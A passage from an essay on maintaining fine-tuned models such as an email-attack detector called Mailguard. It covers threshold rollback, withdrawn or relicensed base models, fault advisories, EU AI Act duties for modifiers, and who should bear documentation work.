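If the maker has deleted the model or made it private, the request returns an error, and the script should alert someone then too. A new commit may only fix a typo in the model card, so the next step is to compare file hashes. The script should also check every model in the lineage, because a warning about the base model may appear only on that model's page.

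Operators should save a detector's blocking threshold with its weights and restore the two together when rolling back. Mailguard, for example, gives each email a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block it. If a new version generally gives higher scores, the operator will have raised the threshold. Restoring the old weights but keeping the higher threshold would let attacks through.

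Staying on a tested version is safe only for a while, because attackers find new wordings. The operator should repeat the test with recent attacks every few months, even if the maker has released no new version.

### When the base is withdrawn, relicensed or found faulty

If Northfield, the base's maker, deletes `textbase-200m`, Mailguard will keep working because its file holds a full set of weights. An adapter would stop loading on any machine without a copy of the base. The Apache-2.0 permission also survives, provided Northfield had the right to give it. Retiring an old model creates no legal problem, but if Northfield withdrew the base after a copyright claim, it may never have had the right to license it.

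If Northfield changes the licence instead, users can continue from the last version released under the old terms. This happened with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers. Within six weeks of its licence change, more than 140 companies had moved to OpenTofu, an independent continuation, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Continuing a model this way is harder because outsiders rarely have the training data and can only fine-tune the last checkpoint.

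Faults in the base model are the most difficult case. When the maker of a software library fixes a bug, developers who depend on it can often just install the new version. A fine-tuned model contains the old base weights, so Harbour Lab would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base and test the result. Anyone who had quantised Mailguard would then have to convert it again. If one publisher has lost interest, the fix can fail to reach everyone who relies on that publisher's version.

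Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers and users how they find out which of their own models or applications a faulty base model affects. Both groups relied more on testing behaviour than on tracing dependencies, and only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had traced a model beyond its immediate parent.

A publisher who finds a fault should leave the repository up, put a warning at the top of the model card and name the affected commits. Deleting the model removes the obvious place for the warning, and deleting the account lets someone else register its name.

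### Advisories and recalls

Software packages have a well-developed warning system, although it took decades to build:

| Step | Software package | Model on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the fault | A public advisory with an identifier and the affected versions | Usually a discussion post or an edited card |
| Find affected products | Tools compare advisories with each product's list of dependencies | Someone follows the `base_model` fields |
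| Discourage new use | On PyPI, the maker can "yank" a version, and installers then skip it unless a user asks for that exact version | The maker can add a warning, restrict access or delete files |
| Repair | Install the corrected version | Fine-tune, merge or convert again |

Neither system can recall copies that people already have. The main advantage of the package system is that warnings reach users who have never heard of the faulty component.

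No major hub seems to automatically warn the publishers or users of derived models when a base model turns out to be faulty. Hugging Face already records the base models that publishers declare, so it could message the owner of every model known to derive from a faulty one. Missing metadata would prevent some owners from being notified. If half of publishers named their base model, and did so independently of one another, a notice would reach half of the first generation of derived models, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third. Comparing weights could identify some of the undeclared base models.

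Fine-tuning may weaken an inherited fault without removing it, whereas a flaw in a software library is either present in a given version or not. A useful advisory for a model would therefore include test inputs so that owners of derived models could measure how much of the fault remains. For a security model, publishing those inputs also helps attackers, which is another reason to have a private contact for each publisher.

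### How EU rules treat people who modify models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Mailguard only labels email, so these duties would not normally apply to it.

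Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original's training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that present a systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

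Foundation-Sec-8B falls far below this threshold. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training 8 billion parameters on 5.1 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of even the lower substitute. Most fine-tuners are much further below the threshold. Those who do exceed it have to document only their own changes and new training data.

The open-source exemption depends on the licence. The Commission requires one that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and must not charge for the model. Apache-2.0 meets the licence requirement. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence probably doesn't, because it excludes the largest companies and bans certain uses. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or, if based outside the EU, appoint an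 EU representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

The Act changed on 27 July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, lighter requirements for some businesses and new banned practices. The Commission's FAQ is older than these amendments and is not legally binding, so a publisher near one of the limits should check the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that wording with the changes marked. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use fines to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

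### Who should do the work

A small detector can take less than a minute to train, as Storey and McCardle's did, but documenting it properly takes far longer. Only 22.0% of the publishers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues fully documented more than 80% of their models, and almost two-thirds said that time pressure often or always hindered documentation. One publisher compared tracking every data source to trying "to count every grain of sand on a beach". Of those surveyed, 60% expected resistance to a compulsory SPDX profile.

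If the whole list were compulsory, some volunteers would probably stop publishing and others would fill the fields with guesses. It makes more sense to ask them only for the base version, the data and the changes, which nobody else knows. Publishers can write these down in minutes if they do it during training.

Hubs could do much of the rest with the least effort per model, because a tool built once would serve millions of repositories. When a publisher chooses a licence, the hub could add the full text. It could also record the base model's current commit, generate a bill of materials and pass on warnings. Adding licence texts automatically would make a wrong label look better supported than it is, so the hub should at least show the base model's licence beside the chosen one and ask the publisher to confirm the copyright holder.

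Base-model makers can save developers who fine-tune their models from repeating the same work. For example, Meta could provide one notice file and one set of test inputs that would work for every fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B. The makers are also usually the first to hear about faults in their models.

Large users have the most to gain from complete records and the most money to pay for them. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that procurement contracts require suppliers to know which models and datasets their products contain, much as the payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components. Such contracts would put pressure on vendors but would not bind volunteers who give models away. A bank that relies on a volunteer's model will have to test it and trace its licences anyway, and it can submit the results as a pull request, as the outside contributor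 did with Protect AI's missing licence file.
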